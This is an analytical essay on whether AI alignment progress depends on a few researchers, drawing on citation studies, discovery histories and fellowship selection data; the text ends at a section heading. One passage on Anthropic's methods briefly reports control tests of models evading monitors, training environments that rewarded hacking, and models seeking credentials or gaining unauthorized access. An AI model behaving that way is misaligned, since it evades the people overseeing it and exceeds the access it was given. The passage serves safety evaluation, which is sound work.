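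Strauss and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities. The universities had 795 such papers between them, while the five companies had only 383, before any splitting of credit. However, the sample leaves out independent non-profits and every university outside the United States, and "safety and reliability" includes research on bias that many alignment researchers wouldn't count as alignment research. Companies probably also get some citations because people who use their models need something to cite.

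Paper counts are much more evenly spread. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led more of the 2,328 conference papers than any other organisation, but its 48 papers were only about 2% of the total. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Only about a quarter of the papers had any confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, and that share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. These numbers are lower bounds, since they depend on a fixed list of organisations and on what authors wrote on the first page or in the acknowledgements. They also exclude the preprints, blog posts and company reports in which much safety work appears. Still, most of the recent growth in published safety research has come from outside the organisations that specialise in it.

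The best data on individual authors come from Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. These papers had 20,690 authors, nearly 20 times McAleese's estimate of the number of people working full time in AI safety.

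Of these authors, 78% appeared on just one of the papers. The other 22% had at least two each, so they held at least 36% of all author credits (9,128 of 25,254), and probably a good deal more. That minimum is fairly modest, and it would be lower among people who stay in the area, because it reflects how many people publish once and then leave.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the links between the safety and ethics communities to 5% of papers. The matching table in the paper is about authors, though, and the result is less dramatic than it sounds. They drew a network connecting people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains.

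A lot of this is inevitable, because researchers with many co-authors tend to lie on the shortest paths between other people, just as a few large airports lie on most of the shortest routes between small towns. Roytburg and Miller allowed for this by comparing the real network with two randomised ones. The first kept every collaboration but shuffled the labels that marked people as safety or ethics researchers. The second rewired the collaborations at random but kept each person's number of co-authors the same.

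| Share of safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired collaborations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Most of the 88.1% therefore arises because some people have many more co-authors than others. Very little of it is specific to the boundary between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also present the network as fragile because the top 1%'s share drops to zero after they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but the share also dropped to zero in both randomised networks.

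A smaller co-authorship network from 2026 covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, which its compilers picked by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, so even the canon isn't the work of a handful of people, at least if every author counts equally. A few academics and people who had changed institutions were highly central, which means that they lay on many of the shortest chains between other authors. People with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for centrality. (The group above that percentile must be much smaller than a quarter of the authors, or there wouldn't be enough such people to fill 60% of it. Presumably most authors tie at zero.)

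Other researchers criticised this corpus as small and dependent on the compilers' taste. One estimated that the publication lists of fellowship programmes alone would bring the total to 400 or 500 papers. Another noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper in the canon. Listed affiliations could also make universities look more central than they are, because fellowship programmes draw mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list their university instead of the programme.

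A bigger problem for measuring concentration is that the corpus contains only papers that people already considered important, so it can show who wrote the successes but not how many other people tried. Centrality is also easy to confuse with contribution. Someone who moves from a university to OpenAI connects two groups of authors, whatever they discovered in either place.

### How much does attention tell us about progress?

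Suppose that attention and progress are both lognormal across researchers, and that their logarithms have a correlation of ρ. The top fraction q of researchers by attention then accounts for a share of progress equal to

Φ(ρσ − z)

where σ is the spread of progress and z has the same meaning as before (1.28 for the top 10%). This is the earlier formula for a top share with σ multiplied by the correlation, because weighting researchers by their progress shifts the bell curve for attention by only ρσ standard deviations.

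| Correlation between attention and progress | Progress from the top 10% by attention, σ = 1 | Progress from the top 10% by attention, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 44% |
| 1 | 39% | 59% |

The formula doesn't include how concentrated attention is. If σ is 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the most-cited 10% of alignment researchers could receive 90% of all citations and still account for only 22% of the progress.

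Nobody has measured this correlation in alignment. It is presumably positive, since researchers read at least some papers before building on them. But company papers get attention for reasons unrelated to their quality, and some useful safety work never becomes a paper. The bibliometric data are decent evidence that a few companies receive a large share of the attention, but weak evidence that a few people are responsible for most of the progress.

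### Which methods do companies use?

A company's use of a method on its most capable model is better evidence that the method is useful than a citation is, because the company suffers if the method doesn't work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes in detail how one leading company trains its models and checks their alignment. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the new system card's section on training.

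The main methods, with an early paper or research group for each, are:

- Learning from human preferences, in which people choose between a model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four co-authors, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced the modern form in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots.
- Training towards a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Yuntao Bai and about 50 colleagues at Anthropic published an early version in 2022.
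- Automated auditing. Anthropic had models probe the new model in about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scored the results. Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to find the failures of another in 2022.
- Monitoring of transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, for signs of cheating. OpenAI researchers showed in 2025 that a monitor catches much more when it can read the reasoning.
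- Control tests, where Anthropic tells the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research set out this approach in 2023.
- MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published it in 2025.
- Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues published this method in 2026.

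The first six methods come from five sources: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Redwood Research, and the Center for AI Safety with Scale AI. The 200 papers in the hand-picked canon, by comparison, had authors at 363 institutions. By this measure, a few research groups seem to account for much of what gets used.

Some names also recur across papers. Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical worries about AI into a technical research agenda. Two of its six authors, Christiano and Dario Amodei, also wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences. Two teams of six drawn at random from a field of 100 people would share 0.36 members on average (6 × 6 / 100), so an overlap of two is more than expected by chance. Tom Brown, another author of the 2017 paper, co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutions with Amodei, Perez and others.

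A few unusually good researchers would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. People who have written one paper together often write another. Amodei also led research at OpenAI and then ran Anthropic, and the head of an organisation may appear on its papers for reasons other than research ability. Seven methods are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The result also depends on how far back the tracing goes. Academics had been working on learning from human feedback for nearly a decade before 2017, and the 2017 paper's statistical model for comparing pairs of options dates from 1952. Making the method work well for large language models then took several more papers and a lot of engineering. A list of first papers leaves out this earlier and later work, which makes progress look more concentrated than it was.

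Much of the work that Anthropic describes has no well-known paper behind it. Its auditing used about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly written by hand, and its staff reviewed hundreds of transcripts. During training, they noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. They audited every environment of this type and found that around half either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. Reinforcement learning would be much less useful for alignment without this kind of checking, and the checking would have no purpose without the training method, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

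Publication counts can be a poor guide to which research gets used. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 657 were about interpretability (research on how models work internally) and only nine were about control. Yet two of Anthropic's main tests of whether its model can evade monitoring are control tests. Some of the field's most useful work may come from a tiny fraction of its papers, or control researchers may mostly publish outside these conferences.

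Anthropic's methods are a biased sample because its staff know their own research best. The same exercise at Google DeepMind would probably find more methods from there.

Companies can also use a method that doesn't work very well. When Anthropic put its models in front of a login screen without giving them a password, every production model tried to get credentials in every test. Outside evaluators, rather than Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access. If current methods aren't good enough for much more capable systems, the most important progress so far might be in research that no company uses yet.

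### What do people in the field think?

Experienced researchers can consider what citations and company documents miss, such as an idea that changed how everyone else thought about a problem, but they have offered few numbers. One is in a comment on the post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. The commenter thought that people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, did about 70% of the work in AI safety when weighted by value.

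The implication for individuals depends on how many people were in each group. If half of all safety researchers were connected to effective altruism, the average member of that group would have done 2.3 times as much as the average outsider. If only a tenth were, the average member would have done 21 times as much. In either case, the estimate describes a community and doesn't show how unequally its members contributed.

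Some people who have worked in the field for years argue that a few individuals did most of the important thinking, and that these were disproportionately the people who were there at the beginning. Early figures such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky took the risks of advanced AI seriously when most academics did not. This could have been luck, since some of the many people with unusual opinions will turn out to be right, but proponents say the same people have kept having better insights than those who came later, which luck wouldn't explain. They conclude that the field should concentrate on reaching a few exceptional people instead of recruiting widely.

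Repeated success is the right thing to look for, but Sinatra and colleagues had citation counts for every paper, while this argument relies on personal impressions of who has good ideas. The founders largely set the standards for judging ideas in the field, so their own ideas tend to do well by those standards. Proponents accept some of this. One explanation they consider is that founders look brilliant because nobody else is as practised in the way of thinking they created. Another is that the field attracted different kinds of people after it became more professional around 2015.

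The people who joined early and are still in the field are also a selected group. Suppose that 30 of today's 600 technical researchers joined early, and that someone's list of the ten best thinkers includes five of them. Early entrants then seem 19 times as likely to make the list as everyone else (5 out of 30, compared with 5 out of 570). But if 100 people joined early and 70 have since left, the rate for early entrants is 5 out of 100, which is less than six times the rate for everyone else. Some later entrants will have left too, though they have had less time to do so. Early entrants have also had more years to produce something memorable.

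Another reply is that early entry spread among friends. About a dozen people who attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time on AI safety, far more than from other colleges at their university. They probably didn't all work out the importance of the problem independently. If friends persuaded each other, being early is better evidence of a person's social circle than of their judgement. This seems a good objection for people who joined after about 2015, when there was already a community to join, but it is weaker for the founders, who had fewer people to copy.

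Ability alone doesn't explain who the field's founders were. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published an influential essay about superhuman AI in 1993, but serious work on making it safe began only around 2000, mostly among students and other outsiders. One reader of Vinge's fiction began to worry about AI takeover as a student in 1994, assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem, and went into cryptography. The founders may have differed from people like this mainly in being willing to act on a strange idea. That trait is valuable in someone starting a field, but having it doesn't mean they were much better at research.

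Judgements of newcomers have a similar problem. Someone hosted about 60 people at alignment retreats in 2022 and 2023 and got a reasonable sense of what at least half of them knew. The host thought only two had a good grasp of the core ideas. This could mean that very few people can contribute, or that few guests shared the host's view of which ideas are central. Such disagreement is common in a field without an agreed foundation.

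A few research groups probably originated a large share of the alignment methods now in use. The evidence neither supports nor rules out the stronger claim that a few individuals account for most of the progress. A reasonable default is that progress is about as concentrated as citations are among established physicists, with roughly a third coming from the top 10% of researchers. The true figure could easily be 20% or 60%, and none of these figures would show whether other people would have produced the same results a little later.

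## Would the most important results have come without the people credited with them?

The counterfactual impact of a result is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if its discoverers had been doing something else. This can be almost the whole value of the result if nobody else was close to finding it. When several groups are close, the first to publish gets most of the citations but only brings the result forward a little.

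Suppose a new alignment method produces 10 units of progress a year, and one team finds it six months before a rival would have. The field has the method for an extra half-year, so the team's counterfactual impact is 5 units. If people use the method for 20 years, it produces 200 units, and historians of the field will probably credit the team with all of them.

Ranking people by counterfactual impact can also produce a different order from ranking them by the value of their results. A result worth 100 units a year has a counterfactual value of only about 8 if a rival is one month behind, while a result worth 10 units a year has a value of 50 if nobody else would have found it for five years. On popular problems, the first group to succeed tends to have a short lead. If five independent groups would each take four years on average to solve a problem, and each has the same chance of succeeding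 every month, the expected wait between the first success and the second is one year.

Making a discovery slightly early matters more if discoveries have to come in sequence, as a participant pointed out in the online discussion *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*. Suppose a result worth 10 units a year arrives every year, and each one depends on the one before. Finding one six months early brings all the later ones forward too, so the gain is 5 units every year instead of 5 units once. The later results come sooner only if the early result was what held up the next one.

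Alignment research may also have a deadline, because a method may be useful only if it exists before someone builds a particular dangerous system. Finding such a method six months earlier matters only if the deadline falls within those six months, but then the method's entire value depends on the lead. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, the chance that it falls within those six months is 5%.

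### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research had two clear cases of near-simultaneous discovery in 2023. The first was a method for reading a language model's activations, the numbers that its units, called neurons, compute as it processes text. Individual neurons often respond to unrelated things. In one small model at Anthropic, the same neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

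A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this. It rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of features from a large dictionary, which it learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, c is the list of weights on the features, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of their sizes. The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable thing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found a feature that was active only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that often comes next.

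*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, came out in September 2023. Anthropic's paper on the same method, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, followed on 4 October, less than five weeks later. The first paper had five authors and the second had 24, with nobody in common. If either team had given up, the field would still have had the central finding that autumn. Without Anthropic's paper, it would have lost some of the detail, since Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion data points and studied their features at much greater length.

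However, the two teams were not independent. Both were responding to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, which listed dictionary learning, the general approach behind sparse autoencoders, as one of three ways forward. Both also cite an interim report from the company Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in which a simple autoencoder recovered known features from artificial activations made from them. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the report, later co-wrote the paper with Cunningham. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, had commented on a draft of the report and, according to *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, replicated its result.

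So by autumn 2023 each team was replaceable, but the method might have taken much longer without *Toy Models* or Conjecture's report. Simultaneous discovery often has a shared cause like this, and the people responsible for the cause may have had more counterfactual impact than any of the discoverers. (Even here there were precedents. Yun and colleagues had applied a similar method to a language model in 2021.)

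Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that the usual quality scores are broadly similar for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. *Position* (2025), however, recommended the method for discovering unknown concepts. Research continues in 2026. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to map the concepts in a model, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites both of the 2023 papers. If the method turns out to have little value for alignment, getting it a few weeks earlier was worth almost nothing.

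### Steering models through their activations

The second case was the finding that people can control a model by changing its activations while it runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this with only two prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They recorded the model's activations for each, subtracted the second set from the first, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations for a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the modified model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

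*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used a few hundred examples of true and false answers to find the parts of a model whose activations best distinguished the two. Shifting those activations towards the true answers made the model Alpaca truthful on 65.1% of questions about common misconceptions, up from 32.5%. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied a wider range of such techniques to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

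The preprints by Li, Turner and Zou appeared in June, August and October 2023, and the three teams shared no authors. Who came first depends on what counts as publication, because Turner's team had described the method online before its preprint. Li's paper lists that description as previous work. Turner and colleagues write that Li's team developed its method independently and that Zou's work followed their own.

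The idea also had earlier versions. In 2016, researchers shifted the activations of image generators in a direction that corresponded to smiling. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to alter a language model's activations. Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors in 2022, though they had to run a separate optimisation for each one. With this much activity, removing any one of the three teams would probably have delayed the general method by months at most. The very simple version with two prompts might have been delayed somewhat longer.

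Steering has since become a research area. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) uses Zou's team's name for the area, although that team was the last of the three to publish. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) tries to achieve more while changing less of the model.

These two cases show that credit in alignment can be a poor guide to counterfactual impact. They don't show how often this happens, because both are known for having several discoverers.

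### Results that nobody else was close to

Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry, is probably the best example of a result that would have come much later without the person credited with it. According to the opening post of *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, the closest earlier work was Harry Nyquist's, some 20 years before, and nobody seems to have come much closer in between. If Shannon brought the theory forward by even ten years, and it was worth 10 units a year, its counterfactual value would be 100 units, compared with 5 for the team that was six months ahead.

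It is hard to verify that a result depended on the person credited with it, because publication removes other people's reason to finish the same work. If someone was a year behind Shannon on information theory, historians might never hear of them. The theory's quick acceptance could mean that others were nearly ready to produce it. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance avoid this problem because biologists ignored them for decades, but several biologists later rediscovered them independently, so Mendel's work may have changed little. Better evidence would be testimony from everyone in a small research community that none of them had been close, though they might say so out of courtesy.

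One participant in the discussion proposed a case nearer to AI, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which is about how models such as neural networks generalise from data. The mathematics it needed dated from about the 1970s, Watanabe's two books came out around 2010 and 2019, and the participant knew of nobody else developing the same theory. Others disagreed at length about whether it explains much. A general difficulty with looking for irreplaceable work is that when nobody else is close to a result, one reason may be that it isn't very useful.

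In alignment, the contribution that depended most on the particular people who made it may be the decision to work on the problem at all. Serious work on safety began long after Vinge's essay, so the few people who started that work could plausibly have sped up the field by years, even if many others could have done the same research.

### The Ortega hypothesis

Even an irreplaceable discoverer may have depended on many less famous people. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of astonishingly mediocre people. Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis and contrast it with the Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. In 1972, Jonathan and Stephen Cole used citation data to argue that only a tiny minority of scientists contribute to progress through their publications,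 and that science would lose little if funders supported only the best.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran a much larger test. They sorted about 868,000 papers from 2003 by how many citations they later received, and did the same for the 9.8 million earlier papers in their reference lists (counting repeats). They reasoned that if Ortega was right, the most-cited papers should cite moderately cited work as often as ordinary papers do. They found that the most-cited papers cited it less often, and cited highly cited work more often. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences, and smallest in the social sciences.

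The pattern hardly changed when Bornmann and colleagues counted only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how many citations they would get. They did this to check whether scientists were just citing whatever was already famous.

This is good evidence that leading scientists build disproportionately on each other's work, but weak evidence against Ortega. In the physical sciences, over 80% of references were to papers outside the top 1%, and even the top papers cited much moderately cited work. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without the moderately cited work. Reference lists also omit technicians and other support, which Ortega's claim about experimental science would include.

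A citation shows that a paper was useful, but it doesn't show that the result depended on the paper's author. Thousands of papers might cite a result that a rival would have published a month later. The Coles' conclusion about funding only the best researchers also assumes that they would do equally well without everyone else.

### What happens when a star scientist dies?

The unexpected death of a leading researcher is the closest thing to an experiment in removing one from a field. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly while still active. Each had an average of 47 co-authors on the faculty of American medical schools. The study compared these co-authors with similar colleagues of stars who had lived.

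After a star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. Across 47 co-authors, this loss equals the output of 2.4 to 3.8 average co-authors, in addition to whatever the star would have published. The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics and for those whose star had been heavily cited. It was no larger when the star had been well connected to the main funding agency, so the co-authors seem to have lost an irreplaceable source of ideas rather than a source of grants.

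The effect on whole fields was different. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the deaths of 452 star scientists, including some who died after long illnesses. They grouped papers into narrow subfields by topic and compared the subfields that had lost a star with similar ones that hadn't.

| Papers in the subfield, excluding the star's own | Change after the star's death |
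|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| Total | +5.2% (imprecise) |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total didn't fall. Much of the growth came from scientists in other fields, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but mostly didn't build on the star's research. Outsiders had apparently hesitated to challenge the stars, since Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that stars had used their control of funding or journals to keep rivals out.

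A star can therefore be irreplaceable to their colleagues even if the field does as well without them. This may overstate how well the field does, since the table leaves out the papers the star would have written. The study also measures only what a field loses when an established leader stops working. The median star died at 61, after publishing their best-known discoveries, so the study can't show what would have happened if that person had never entered science.

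Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so many people nearby could enter a subfield. Technical AI safety has several hundred people, and some of its agendas have only one or two, who might have no successors. But it borders machine learning, a very large field whose researchers already write many of the published safety papers.

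### Do alignment researchers stack?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment non-profit, has argued that the field's leading researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people don't finish the job in a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person who is able to lead research starts a new direction. Christiano's work didn't speed up Yudkowsky's, and later arrivals such as John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy didn't speed up either of them. Collaborators and operational support might make one such person twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting more than one leader to work on the same direction, and they had failed.

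He doesn't regard this as a mistake. People with any promising intuition about alignment are rare and the range of possible approaches is enormous, so two such people will seldom have the same intuition. But it worries him, because if every direction took exactly 30 years of work to succeed, starting new ones would never bring the solution sooner than 30 years after the first one began.

But some research directions take longer to succeed than others, and nobody knows in advance which are quick. More people can try more directions, which makes an early success more likely. How much this helps depends on how much the times vary. The table gives the expected number of years until the first success, assuming that all the directions start together and eventually work.

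| Time that each direction needs | 1 direction | 5 directions | 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| At least 10 years, then 20 more on average | 30 | 14 | 11 |
| 30 years on average, with no minimum | 30 | 6 | 1.5 |

(In the last two rows, success is equally likely in any year once the minimum has passed.)

In the last row, five people working separately do exactly as well as five people who stack perfectly. That is too optimistic, because nobody solves a hard theoretical problem in the first month. The middle row seems more realistic, and it partly supports both sides. Going from one direction to five saves 16 years, but the next 15 directions save only three more years. Soares accepts that extra directions help somewhat in expectation. The disagreement is mainly about how long the minimum time is compared with the time left before very capable AI.

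Another reply is that failed directions help later researchers, who can read about them and avoid repeating them, which is a slow form of stacking. Critics have also blamed the field's habits. Academics usually have to build on existing work to get published, while independent alignment researchers can reinvent an idea in their own terms and get more attention for it. If that is the cause, better incentives or management could make researchers stack more.

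The history of sparse autoencoders is a fairly clear counterexample, at least for experimental work. *Toy Models* suggested the method, Conjecture tried it on artificial data, two separate teams used it on small language models, and within 20 months of the suggestion it had been applied to a commercial model. Each step used the one before. But Soares was talking about people with new visions for solving alignment, and he might well consider all of this incremental.

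Researchers are easier to replace in work where contributions add up. An additional researcher reliably speeds up that work, but someone else would often have done the same thing a few months later. Where contributions don't add up, a research direction may end when its leader leaves, so its success or failure depends almost entirely on that person.

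## Can exceptional researchers be identified in advance, and how much does personal fit matter?

The heavy-tailed distribution of research impact can guide someone's career choice only if they can predict, at least roughly, where in it they would fall. As 80,000 Hours points out, a heavy tail that comes from luck alone has little practical importance. Personal fit is how well a person can expect to do in a role compared with others who do it. It matters more if lasting differences between people are large and good evidence about them is available early.

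Daniel and Todd give a reason to expect predicted performance to be somewhat heavy-tailed even when the evidence is poor. If it is equally likely to be heavy-tailed or thin-tailed, the average of the two distributions is still heavy-tailed, though less so. This seems right, but knowing the shape of the distribution doesn't help a person who has no idea where they fall in it.

### Early citation records

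The best-known forecasts use the Q model, which splits a paper's citations into a stable personal factor (Q) and luck. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from physicists' first 20 papers and used it to predict their later h-index, the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. By the 40th paper, 71% of physicists were within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with the 95% or so expected if the model had captured all of the uncertainty. According to Daniel and Todd, the predictions missed for about 40% of physicists who wrote more than 70 papers.

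Even this overstates how well anyone can predict future work. An h-index never falls, so a forecast of it partly reflects papers already published. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports that an earlier regression model became much less accurate when researchers used it to forecast the increase in the h-index instead of its level, and that it was almost useless for early-career researchers.

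Sinatra and colleagues also plotted a curve to test whether Q identifies Nobel laureates. The area under such a curve (AUC) is a standard measure of how well a score predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen laureate has a higher Q than a randomly chosen physicist without the prize. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Every laureate in the sample had a higher Q than roughly 75% of the other physicists, so the AUC must be at least about 0.75.

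*Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020) objected that this is less impressive than it sounds because laureates are so rare. Simkin estimated from the published graphs that there were 25 laureates and about 2,890 other physicists. A cut-off low enough to include all 25 laureates also includes 734 others. Only five of the 25 physicists with the highest Q were laureates, which gives a correlation of 0.19.

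Simkin considers this correlation low, but I think it is still a useful signal. Five of the 25 people at the top of the list (20%) had won a prize, more than 20 times the rate in the whole sample, which was under 1%. But the other 80% hadn't won, and an individual has to plan for that possibility.

None of this helps someone much in deciding whether to enter a field. Sinatra and colleagues counted citations ten years after publication, so a forecast based on the first six years of a career can't be made until 16 years after the career begins. It would also be less accurate than one based on the first 15 years of publications. The main sample also leaves out everyone who quit early, and quitting early is one of the outcomes a newcomer would most like to predict.

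Past success can also stop being informative. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied programmers who publish software packages, and measured the impact of each contribution by how many other packages came to depend on it. They compared contributions by the same person that were one step apart, two steps apart and so on. A lasting personal advantage should keep even distant contributions correlated, whereas momentum from a recent success should fade. Only about a fifth of the correlation was lasting, though this is probably an underestimate because most of the contributions included had no measurable impact. If research engineering is similar, a recent success predicts how a person's next project will do better than it predicts their work over the next decade.

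### Mathematical Olympiad scores

Test results from before a career begins avoid most of these problems. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, including those who never became mathematicians. Their scores averaged 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications, 4.3% more citations (4.5% in an earlier version of the paper), and a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting a doctorate in mathematics.

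These effects compound, so a score one standard deviation (11 points) higher is associated with about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Someone with a perfect score would have about three times as many citations as someone with an average one. This estimate is rough because most participants never published any mathematics, but the difference is large for a two-day exam taken at school. According to Daniel and Todd, the link between scores and citations is nearly as strong among those who completed a doctorate, so it isn't only because high scorers are more likely to stay in mathematics.

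In the same data, participants from low-income countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. That is about as large as the effect of a 13-point difference in score. If a person's circumstances can offset more than a standard deviation of measured talent, a forecast based on talent alone will often be wrong.

The differences are larger at the very top. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) found that 3% of Olympiad gold medallists in mathematics later win a major science prize, 60 times the rate for MIT graduates. A medal is therefore a good sign for someone's prospects, but lacking one is hardly a bad sign, because medallists from all the international science olympiads together win only 10% of these prizes.

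It's also unclear how far this carries over to alignment. Olympiad problems are more like mathematical research than like designing an experiment on a language model, and they always have a solution. I expect the scores to predict success better in theoretical alignment research than in empirical work, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Selection for the MATS fellowship

The most detailed evidence from AI safety comes from MATS (2026), an analysis of who gets into the MATS fellowship and how they do there. It is dated 10 May 2026 and has no named author. It is probably internal, because it uses applications and evaluations that only MATS would have. But MATS doesn't seem to have officially published it, so it deserves less trust than a signed paper would.

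About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened the applications and scored the ones that passed, and about 600 applicants reached the final stage. Mentors then ranked the applicants to their own research streams, and about 120 (5.5%) received offers. Mentors hadn't yet rated this cohort, so the evidence on performance comes from the three previous cohorts.

The main measure of performance is the average of a mentor's ratings for domain skill, research execution, alignment with the programme's mission and knowledge of AI safety. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports how much of the variation in these ratings the features of an application could explain. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* does the same for one feature, the score on a commercial coding test.

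| | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows in the main regression | 57 | 67 | 55 |
| Variance in mentor ratings explained by the application | 8% | 34% | 26% |
| The same, adjusted for the number of features | about 0% | 24% | 12% |
| AUC of the coding test for admission | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of the coding test with mentor ratings | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |

The text accompanying the first set of figures describes them all as below 25%, but two of the three are not. All three fall below 25% after an adjustment that MATS doesn't seem to have made. A regression with many features and few people will explain some of the variance by chance, even if the features are random numbers. The third row adjusts for this, assuming five features in cohort 7 and nine in each of the other two, as the description of the method suggests.

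The AUCs in MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* are almost no evidence that applications predict whether a fellow will go on to publish. They range from 0.72 to 0.78, but MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to fit it. The largest cohort had 87 fellows, of whom 13 had published, and its model used nine features. If those features were random numbers, the model would typically still reach an in-sample AUC of about 0.75, and the reported figure is 0.753. An applicant's previous publication record was the strongest feature in the two most recent cohorts, which is plausible.

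Part of the difficulty may be that the ratings are poor measures of research ability. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation across the four ratings, so mentors may not be judging the four qualities separately. Reviewers also score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these scores correlated at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with the mentors' ratings, and practically not at all with later publication. An application form can't be expected to predict either assessment well if the two barely agree about the same fellow in the same programme.

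### Why data on admitted fellows hide part of the relation

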